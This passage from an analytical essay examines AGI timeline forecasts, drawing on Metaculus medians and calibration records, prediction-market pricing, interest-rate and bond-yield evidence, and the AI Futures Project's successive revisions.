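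The Turing test is the doubtful part of his claim. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, written when GPT-4 was new, calls it the hardest of the four items because it is the only one with an opponent. In the contest's final, four judges each questioned every bot alongside a human for 25 minutes, and a bot had to fool at least two of them. If each judge could only guess, even a perfect imitation would have only an 11/16, or 69%, chance of passing.

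The Loebner contest last took place in 2019. Metaculus had to resolve a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as ambiguous a month after it opened. The weakly general AI question can still be resolved without the contest because it requires only a test of the same type. Metaculus's policy is also to replace a defunct source with a working equivalent, and its administrators alone decide what counts.

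For the question to resolve, someone also has to run the tests. In *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one commenter suggested that OpenAI might already be able to build such a system, and that the main uncertainty was when anyone would find it worthwhile. Another thought it would be amusing if a system failed on the technicality of not playing *Montezuma's Revenge*. A laboratory gains little from having its best model explore a 1984 video game, so the question could stay open long after the capability exists.

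The general AI question is less likely to depend on such a detail, because it requires a robot to build a model car, which an exam cannot test. This requirement also makes the question stricter than definitions of AGI that cover only remote work. The question is looser in another respect, because a system could meet all four requirements and still be unable to manage a month-long project.

Metaculus has also changed the general AI question. According to an older description in the Longterm Wiki, a system had to score at least 75% in every MMLU subject as well as average 90%. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that the 75% minimum had been removed by February 2026. This probably hardly affected the forecast date, because models could already nearly pass the exam and a system still has to control the robot and pass the Turing test. On a related question, an undated Metaculus forecast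 put the first pass in a long, informed, adversarial Turing test at May 2029.

### The medians from 2020 to October 2026

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | Time away | General AI | Time away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | | |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | 20 years | mid-2057 | 35 years |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 3 years | October 2031 | 8.5 years |
| About February 2025 | | | April 2030 | 5 years |
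| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months | July 2032 | 6.9 years |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 | 6.7 years |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months | November 2030 | 4.0 years |

The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. According to its summary, the forecast dates for both questions moved about 25 years earlier over the preceding year. That is right for general AI, but by the article's own figures, the date for weakly general AI moved only 17 years. The headline also used the date for weakly general AI, the easier question, which was almost six years earlier than the date for general AI.

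After 2023, the Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI began to move later. On 31 August 2025 the forecast was 19 April 2027, and on 20 June 2026 it was 23 June 2028. It had moved 431 days in 293 days. If the yearly chance of such an AI arriving were constant, the passage of time alone would explain 293 days of that shift, but not the other 138.

By 26 October 2026, Metaculus's forecast dates had reversed direction. They were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI, respectively more than nine months and two years earlier than in June.

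The site's dates are not fully consistent. On a third question, forecasters expected superintelligent AI 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the median for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. This may not be a real contradiction, because only 357 people answered the third question and adding two medians can give too early a date when both distributions have long tails.

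### Did the dates drift predictably?

Given conservation of expected evidence, a long movement in one direction suggests that forecasters are updating too slowly. The law applies to fixed claims, not medians, so testing for this requires a claim such as "general AI by October 2031". The following figures are the probabilities of that claim on each Metaculus curve, using straight lines between the published quartiles.

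| Date of reading | Chance of general AI by October 2031 |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 50% |
| About February 2025 | 55% |
| August 2025 | 46% |
| October 2025 | 41% |
| June 2026 | 41% |
| October 2026 | 54% |

The second figure comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). Since 2023, the probability has risen, fallen and risen again, ending close to where it started, so it shows no sign of drifting in one direction.

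The year before looks more suspicious. A good forecaster's successive changes are uncorrelated, and the forecast ends at 0 or 1, so if it starts at p, the expected sum of its squared changes is

E[Σ(change)²] = p(1 − p)

If the 2022 curve, with its median in 2057, gave general AI a 10% chance by October 2031, the expected movement (the sum of squared changes in probability) over the question's whole life would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The rise from 10% to 50% in one year contributed 0.4² = 0.16. But a rational forecaster who starts at 10% can still have up to a one in five chance of reaching 50%, if strong evidence happens to arrive, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out that year. The date for weakly general AI fell at the same time, but this adds little evidence because largely the same people were reacting to the same news.

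A convincing test would check, across many unrelated questions, whether a rise in the forecast one month predicts another rise the next. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that forecasts were less accurate on questions where they had moved more. That doesn't establish whether one rise predicts another, because a hard question would produce both more movement and less accurate forecasts.

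Extrapolating from past changes in the forecasts is a different mistake. While the predicted dates were still getting earlier, a participant in an online forum fitted a line to the forecasts from 2022 onward. On that line, the predicted date moved 16 years earlier each year. Since the current date also moved a year later, the gap between them shrank by 17 years per year, and the two would meet on Halloween 2023. The participant may not have been serious, but the line measured how fast opinions were changing, not how fast AI was improving, and there was no reason to expect opinions to keep changing at that speed.

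The result also depended on where the fitted line started. The forecast date had moved later throughout 2021, so a line fitted to that year would have shown it continuing to move later. Another participant thought the same data might show one steep update in early 2022 followed by little change. Three years after that Halloween, the median forecast date for weakly general AI was still ten months away.

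### The record on resolved AI questions

In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus reports that events it rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. This figure covers all subjects, and AI seems to be harder to forecast. Metaculus staff scored the community's forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and on 88 that asked for a date or quantity.

| Type of question | Resolved questions | Community's score | Score of an uninformed forecast |
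|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (Brier score) | 64 | 0.207 | 0.25 |
| Date or quantity (CRPS) | 88 | 0.096 | 0.172 |

The second measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), extends the Brier score to whole curves. If F is the forecast curve and x the outcome, with the allowed range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(y) − 1[y ≥ x])² dy

where 1[y ≥ x] is 1 if y is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. This is the average Brier score over every question of the form "will the answer be at most y?"

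The community outscored an uninformed forecast on both measures, and its lead on dates and quantities was too large to be explained by luck. But on those questions the uninformed forecast spreads its probability evenly over the whole allowed range, which makes it easy to beat when the range is wide. The community's Brier score of 0.207 on the AI questions is nearly twice its 0.108 on questions about all subjects that resolved in 2021. Harder questions would explain some of the gap. In the staff's simulations, perfectly calibrated forecasts on the AI questions would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

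These scores don't show whether the community expects AI too early or too late. An outside volunteer had earlier checked 259 AI questions for such a bias. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen, the forecasts implied about 17 successes, and 11 occurred. Only two of 16 questions about quantities resolved inside the middle half of the forecast, compared with the eight or so expected. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would do that badly about once in 500 times. Progress was faster or less safe than forecast in eight of the 14 misses and slower or safer in the other six, so the forecasters were overconfident about quantities but not clearly biased in either direction.

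Date questions are the closest match to the AGI questions, but they are also the most prone to bias, because a question about a distant event can only have resolved by now if the event came early. Of the 41 date questions in the volunteer's sample, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast. Those seven alone suggest that the community was too cautious, while the full sample suggests the opposite. The community had given 11 of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by then, and its forecasts implied at least 5.75 successes among those 11, compared with the four that had occurred.

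Even that count depends on Metaculus settling its questions promptly. The person who wrote many overdue AI questions told the volunteer that he would resolve up to 40 of them within weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so. If many of those events had happened, the evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon would weaken or disappear.

More recent forecasts have instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred, and that superforecasters were furthest off. The older record therefore doesn't justify adding a few years to every Metaculus date.

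In spring 2023, the Metaculus community gave a 50% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by January 2026. Metaculus has not recognised any such system. Unless it later rules that one arrived before then, a forecaster who gave the same claim a 10% chance will have assigned 90% to the actual outcome, compared with the community's 50%. That is modest evidence in favour of the forecaster over the community, with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 to 1.

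### What moved the dates in 2025 and 2026

A Metaculus forecast date can change from one year to the next because of new evidence about AI, a different group of forecasters, or a technicality in the question's criteria. Comparing the two questions helps separate these causes. News about AI should usually move both dates in the same direction, whereas a technicality may affect only one.

New forecasters could explain the first of the recent shifts. According to Metaculus, the median date for general AI moved 27 months later between about February and August 2025, while the number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to 1,741. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated their forecasts, the 242 newcomers would have held about 95% of the weight in the median. Some surely did update, so 95% is an extreme case, but the median could have moved that far without any of them changing their minds.

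From October 2025 to June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the date for general AI moved four months earlier. A likely reason is that nobody was running the tests for weakly general AI, the easier question, so forecasters kept postponing a date that depended on those tests. Bad news about AI progress would not explain why the two dates moved in opposite directions.

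Both dates then moved earlier between June and October 2026, which fits new evidence better than a change in who was forecasting. The total number of forecasters on the general AI question stayed at about 1,900. That doesn't rule out a change in the active group as the cause, because a few dozen people returning to update their forecasts would be enough to move the date.

A technicality probably contributed to the change in the easier question's forecast. On 26 October, the forecast's lower quartile was 23 September 2026, so the community gave more than a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed. This is coherent because Metaculus asks when a system met the criteria, even if its administrators confirm this later. Some forecasters may think an existing model qualifies, and others may not have updated old forecasts.

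If Metaculus ruled that no system had qualified so far, the 25% of probability that lies in the past would be removed. The new median would be the date by which half of the remaining 75% had accumulated, which is the 62.5% point on the old curve (25% + 37.5%). That point lies between September 2027 and November 2029, in roughly the autumn of 2028, so the ruling alone would delay the published date by about a year. Such a ruling would affect the general AI question less because its lower quartile is in March 2028. That forecast's move from 2033 to 2030 is therefore better evidence that forecasters have changed their view of AI itself.

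## Real-money markets and interest rates

Unlike Metaculus forecasters, traders in a prediction market risk money. Their contracts usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects to collect 30 cents per contract on average, so they expect to profit by buying when the price is below 30 cents and betting against the event when it is above. If enough informed people trade this way, the price settles near their shared estimate of the probability. This reasoning ignores the wait for the payout, which matters far more for a contract on AGI than for one on next month's election.

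### What it costs to bet against AGI

Suppose a contract on "AGI within four years" trades at 10 cents, and a trader is certain that AGI won't arrive by then. To bet against it, the trader pays 90 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if AGI doesn't arrive. The yearly return is

(1 / 0.90)^(1/4) − 1 = 2.7%

If safe government debt pays 4% a year, the same 90 cents grows to $1.05 over the four years. The trader is right about AGI but would earn less from the bet, so the price can stay at 10 cents even though the true chance is zero. The bet beats the safe investment only if the opposite contract costs less than $1/1.04⁴, or 85.5 cents, so the AGI contract would have to trade above 14.5 cents before anyone had a reason to correct it.

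Buyers on the other side also want compensation for waiting. If everyone agrees that the chance is p, they will pay at most 0.855p for the AGI contract and at most 0.855(1 − p) for its opposite. But the two prices have to add up to $1, because that is what the exchange pays out on each pair. Nobody who holds these beliefs will trade at any price between

0.855p and 0.855p + 0.145

A true chance of 10% is therefore compatible with any price from 9 to 23 cents, and a true chance of 50% with any price from 43 to 57 cents. If prices tend to settle in the middle of these ranges, they overstate the chances of unlikely events.

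An exchange can remove the problem by paying interest on money tied up in open bets. If it pays 4%, a trader who bets against AGI earns the same interest as a bondholder and keeps the 10-cent profit. If it pays 3% while safe debt pays 4%, a worthless four-year contract can still trade at up to 4.2 cents. Paying interest only on idle cash doesn't help, because the trader gives up that interest by placing the bet.

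### Three contracts on what OpenAI says

The best-known AGI contracts depend on an announcement by OpenAI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows one that appears to come from the American exchange Kalshi. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists a similar contract on Polymarket, where people trade with cryptocurrency. On Manifold, where people bet play money, an older market asked *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*

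| Market | What counts as yes | Deadline | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, as shown by Solflare | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | End of 2026 | 15% (April 2026) |
| The same | The same | End of 2027 | 26% (April 2026) |
| The same | The same | End of 2029 | 44% (April 2026) |
| Polymarket | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI | End of 2026 | 12% (June 2026) |
| Manifold (play money) | OpenAI or a top executive claims to have achieved AGI | End of 2025 | 15% after one trade in 2025 |

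The three markets differ in who decides the outcome. Solflare names OpenAI as the source. On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer, which stands unless another person disputes it. ClearMarket warns that the contract relies on a consensus of reports and has no rule for breaking a tie. The Manifold market would also have counted a remark by an executive such as Sam Altman, which is easier to get than a company announcement.

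The cost of waiting affects prices for later dates much more than prices for nearer ones. If the exchange paid no interest and safe debt paid 4%, the April price of 44% for the end of 2029 could reflect a true chance anywhere from 35% to 51%. For the end of 2026, the range is only 12% to 15%. Waiting also can't explain Polymarket's 12% in June, since a bet against the announcement would have earned about 14% in seven months if it won.

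The passage of time alone can explain the fall from 15% in April to 12% in June, so the fall isn't a sign of bad news about AI. If an announcement is equally likely on every day of the year, a 15% chance with 272 days left becomes 11.8% with 211 days left. The two prices come from different exchanges, so the close match is partly luck.

A capability contract would need a test, as Metaculus's question on general AI has. With an announcement contract, OpenAI can settle the question by making a statement. It might claim AGI on a loose definition because the claim is good publicity, or build AGI and say nothing for legal or commercial reasons. If another laboratory gets there first, the contract can expire worthless in a world that has AGI. The price therefore mixes three quantities:

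price = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI exists) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement anyway)

A price of 44% fits a 60% chance of AGI if OpenAI would announce it 60% of the time when it exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't. It also fits a 30% chance of AGI if those figures are 80% and 29%. Traders on the Manifold market argued about how readily OpenAI would declare AGI. One thought that a reported condition of $100 billion in profits would keep the company from doing so for years. Another replied that OpenAI only had to make the claim and was already hinting at it, although many people wouldn't call the result AGI.

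### Thin markets and distant dates

Prices are also less reliable when little money is traded. On the Manifold market, a single bet of 500 units of play money moved the probability from 23% to 15%. ClearMarket lists a volume of $78,000 for the Polymarket contract. One determined trader could shift a market of that size, and a professional would earn little from spending a week on research to correct the price. A move of several points in such a contract may therefore reflect one person's opinion.

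There is much less evidence about how accurate markets are over long periods. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, three economists who tried to infer AI timelines from bond prices in a January 2023 post, say market forecasts still need to be tested over longer horizons. They also want contracts on long-run economic growth, with enough trading to make the prices informative. Until somebody does that work, a good record on elections and sports is little evidence of how accurate a contract that runs to 2030 will be, because the cost of waiting grows with every year.

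Government bonds avoid both difficulties. Private investors held about $17 trillion of American government debt when Chow and colleagues wrote, some of it repayable after 30 years, and they hold it to earn interest. But the terms of the bonds don't refer to AI, so a forecast has to come from a theory of why people lend.

### From expected growth to the interest rate

People save because they expect an extra dollar to be useful later. If they expect to be far richer in 20 years, or dead, they have less reason to save, and borrowers must offer a higher rate to attract lenders. The standard formula, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is

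r = ρ + δ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer having things now rather than later. Chow and colleagues include the yearly risk of death, δ, in ρ. The growth rate of consumption is g, and σ measures how strongly people want to spread consumption evenly over time.

With impatience at 1%, no risk of death and σ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If people come to expect 10% growth, the rate rises to 11%, and the price of a bond that pays $100 in 20 years falls from $55 to $12. Anyone who foresaw the change could make a lot of money by betting against long bonds. A 1% yearly risk of human extinction would add another percentage point to the rate.

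The size of the effect depends on σ. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), estimated σ from economists' growth forecasts and interest rates in dozens of countries. The estimates range from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53. With a σ of 0.53, the same rise in expected growth would lift the real rate by 4.2 points instead of 8. With a σ of 0.2, it would lift the rate by 1.6 points.

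Actual rates were low. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong, and they leaned toward the first explanation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also cites interest rates and asset prices as a sign that investors thought such AI improbable.

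### What a low rate can rule out

Nobody is certain when transformative AI will come, so Chow and colleagues put whole timeline forecasts into their model. They assumed that its arrival would lead to extinction in 15% of cases and to 30% yearly growth in the rest. A simple approximation reproduces their results. In either case, money repaid after the arrival is worth very little to the lender, because the lender is dead or extremely rich. If P is the chance of arrival before a bond matures in T years, the bond loses roughly a fraction P of its value, and the yearly rate must rise by about

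−ln(1 − P) / T

| Timeline forecast held by investors at the end of 2022 | Chance within 30 years | Rise by this formula | Rise in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% by 2027, same yearly risk afterwards | 98% | 13.9 points | 13.0 points |
| 50% by 2032, same yearly risk afterwards | 88% | 6.9 points | 6.5 points |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast | 63% | 3.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
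| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |

Investors who believed either of the two shortest forecasts would have pushed real rates far above anything in Chow and colleagues' data, where they never exceeded 5%. The forecasts in the lower rows would be much harder to detect. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. The model also predicts a rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI, 1.2 points above the actual rate. That error is as large as the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors didn't expect transformative AI within ten years, but they reveal little about whether investors gave it a 5% or a 25% chance by the 2040s. Low rates are also compatible with AGI by 2030 if investors expected it to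 affect growth slowly.

The same limits apply to rates in 2026. If AI were the only influence, a 30-year real rate one percentage point above its level at the end of 2022 would imply a 26% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. But ordinary changes in inflation, government borrowing and central-bank policy can easily move the rate that much, so the level alone isn't enough to attribute such a rise to AI.

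### Would investors know?

Low interest rates are evidence for late AI only if bond traders have thought about AI and acted on their conclusions. Chow and colleagues argue that somebody would have done so, given the money at stake. If rates were three percentage points too low, investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against American government bonds. They also give examples of traders uncovering hidden information. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, traders seem to have identified the responsible contractor before any official finding. When the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the share prices of lithium producers soared, although lithium's role was secret.

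These examples show how fast prices adjust to facts that somebody already knows, but in 2022 nobody knew when transformative AI would arrive. Participants in that year's forecasting tournament, who had the same public information as bond traders, were surprised by how fast language models improved. Betting against long bonds also resembles betting against a four-year AGI contract. A trader who is right may have to wait many years and could run out of money first if rates fall. A trader who expects extinction may never be able to collect. Chow and colleagues reply that such a person should borrow now and spend the money, which benefits them even if the market never corrects. That is sound advice, but few people can borrow for 30 years at anything like the government's rate, so such borrowing has little effect on bond prices.

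The argument doesn't require households to understand AI. In one model that Chow and colleagues cite, consumers are short-sighted but financial markets are forward-looking, and interest rates still respond. The argument's weak point is its assumption that enough professional investors looked that far ahead, which can't be tested from the low rate alone.

### Unequal gains and other influences

Another objection is that rates wouldn't rise even if investors foresaw transformative AI. The Ramsey rule assumes that everyone gains equally. If AI makes the owners of technology companies rich but leaves most people worried about their jobs, the majority may save more. Chow and colleagues answered that wealthy people have more influence on asset prices, and that growth of 30% a year couldn't happen without broad benefits.

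The economist Caleb Maresca has since built a model in which that answer fails. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The Ramsey calculation gave an interest rate of 11% for nearly the same rise in growth. In Maresca's model, the gains go to people who hold risky assets such as shares, and the people who set the price of safe bonds may become poorer. The extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20%. His conclusion depends on who is assumed to gain. In his earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise because households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives.

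Uncertainty can also lower rates, since people save more when they fear a bad outcome. The formula then gains a term for the variance of growth:

r = ρ + δ + σg − ½σ²Var

With σ at 1, growth would need a standard deviation of 40 percentage points to cancel the eight-point rise in interest rates from faster growth. That is enormous, so ordinary uncertainty doesn't explain how short timelines could coexist with low rates. Fear of a disaster that people survive is a more plausible explanation. Safe bonds still pay out after such a disaster, when money is scarce and therefore more valuable, so this fear raises demand for them and lowers rates. Fear of extinction has the opposite effect because nobody would be left to repay.

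Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that prevent ageing, an extra dollar could be as useful to a rich person in 2050 as it is today. People would then have no reason to save less, and expected growth wouldn't raise rates.

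Interest rates depend on much besides expected growth. In the paper's data, countries with higher growth forecasts tend to have higher real rates, but the forecasts account for between 1% and 27% of the variation, depending on the regression. Chow and colleagues argue that growth on the scale of transformative AI would outweigh all other influences. That is plausible if investors regard such growth as certain, but not if they give it a 15% chance.

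### Bond yields around 30 model releases

A more direct test is to track bond prices around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for US government bonds. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, changed from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, and repeated the analysis with 15 trading days on each side.

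Bond yields fell, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could produce this by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and recalculating the change for each set. They also used Metaculus to sort the releases, counting a release as a sign of faster progress if the median date for general AI moved earlier around it, and slower progress if the date moved later. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds they tested.

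| Releases | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 signs of faster progress | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 signs of slower progress | 0.976 | 0.744 |

A stricter test, which keeps the release dates and shifts the bond data in time, gives weaker results. For the 17 faster releases, the probability is 0.030 with the shorter window and 0.120 with the longer one. Dropping any single release, including the March 2023 one that came days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, makes little difference.

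A bigger concern is that the releases are close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates fell in 2025, and each window covers 30 days on either side of a release, so an average trading day that year was in about four windows at once. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it assumes that every release affects yields equally, or equally within the faster and slower groups. They call this an imperfect solution.

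The 2025 version by Andrews and Farboodi found a similar decline in yields around releases in 2023 and 2024. An MIT Sloan article about that version mistakenly says that bond prices fell. A bond's price rises when its yield falls.

### The wrong sign for a simple reading

Chow and colleagues' theory implies that good news about AI should raise yields. By the approximation above, a release that raised the chance of transformative AI within 30 years from 30% to 31% should add about 0.05 percentage points to the 30-year rate. Instead, yields fell most around the releases that made Metaculus forecasters expect general AI sooner.

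One version of the standard theory implies that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or cut the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, more than the 30-year real rate at the end of 2022. It seems unlikely that investors concluded from each new model that AI would matter less, and Andrews and Farboodi regard the assumptions of this version of the theory as implausible.

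They consider several alternatives. Maresca's account fits the direction of the result, because the same news can be good for shareholders and bad for the people who price bonds. Another possibility is that AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain and put some of it into safe bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but the price of insurance against an American default showed no clear pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against that last explanation. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, from the large bond investor PIMCO, nevertheless includes better expected public finances and more saving out of caution among the reasons AI may lower rates.

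None of these accounts explains why yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases weren't really disappointing. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose slightly on average even around those releases. But most of that increase came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast reached 95% and had little room left to rise.

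The choice of laboratories may also matter. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which users can access only through the developer, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. All the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample were closed. Their results were similar after they added Meta and DeepSeek, which released open models, but the total effect of AI news on yields is probably smaller than their main estimate.

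The bond study suggests that investors do pay attention to AI, which weakens the claim that rates were low because nobody in the market had thought about it. The study also weakens the argument that low rates mean transformative AI is far off. If faster AI progress lowers yields, as it seems to have done since 2022, rates could also have been low because investors expected transformative AI soon.

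## Combining the sources: the AI Futures Project's revisions and a worked update

Trends, surveys, panels and market prices each supply part of a forecast, but few people publish how they combine them. The AI Futures Project does so several times a year, in enough detail for readers to separate new measurements from changed assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the project and was the lead author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, usually gives later dates than Kokotajlo.

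### Revisions from April 2025 to November 2026

The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2028, and Lifland's dates were even later.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | about 2028 (for AGI) | 2030 | |
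| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | Assumptions |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Trend data, some assumptions |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (was end of 2028) | 2027 (was about 2030) | METR's report on Anthropic |

The milestone changes from row to row. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The automated coder, which is slightly easier to achieve, arrives when such a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a superhuman AI researcher, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

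The December 2025 revision came mainly from rethinking the previous model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland's own median moved by only about two years. He had published 2030 instead of the old model's December 2028, to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. After news articles misread the change, the team wrote a clarification in January 2026, which Longterm Wiki summarises as showing gradual shifts.

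AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the reasons for the April 2026 revision, which makes them easier to separate. After METR released a new task suite and results for new models, both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time for time horizons, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

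A rough calculation shows how much each change contributed. In April, late 2029 was about 43 months away. If the wait shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, it becomes

43 × 4/5.5 = 31 months

which is 12 months sooner. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes log₂(3) = 1.6 doublings, or another 6 months. That leaves 25 months and a date of May 2028, in line with Kokotajlo's new median. The close match is partly luck, since the full model also lets AI speed up its own development, but it suggests that about two thirds of the shift came from the trend and a third from the assumption. Opus 4.6 influenced his date twice, once as a point on the trend and once through the impression it made.

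Lifland did not change his requirement. The same calculation moves his forecast from early 2032 to about January 2031, a shift half a year smaller than the one he published. The new models' higher starting point may explain the difference.

### The August methods

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged two large weaknesses in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how far growth in horizons will accelerate, and their answers lead to very different dates. The team therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, then

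months to wait = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift and U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5 months, which give 21 months and a date of May 2028.

The least certain input is today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at 4 on average. The formula gives May 2029 if u is 1.2 and September 2027 if u is 4.

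Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods produced similar dates in the full model, and grew somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because each method estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the model turns all three estimates into dates using the same projection of effective compute. An error in that projection would move all three dates together. The authors also concede that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his own.

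The August medians were about half a year earlier than April's. The forecasters differed far more in their 90% dates than in their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. The team also specified that its forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, which it had previously left vague. A forecaster who gives some probability to a government-imposed pause should use later dates than these.

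### November's surprise

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised again five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. METR had estimated that the company's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. With METR's more exact figure of 1.9 times, the pace due to AI is

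1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times

This effect is much larger than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power. In August, Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

The team then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
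| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

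The last row of the table is a direct use of Bayes' rule. The model produces thousands of possible futures with different inputs, and the team discarded those that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. But this treats METR's estimate as correct. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. A forecaster who began at 4% should then move to

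(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

A forecaster who trusted the August model less and started at 15% would move to 51%. Uncertainty remains, since at the bottom of METR's range AI would account for a speedup of only 1.24 times. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times before the report. METR also writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

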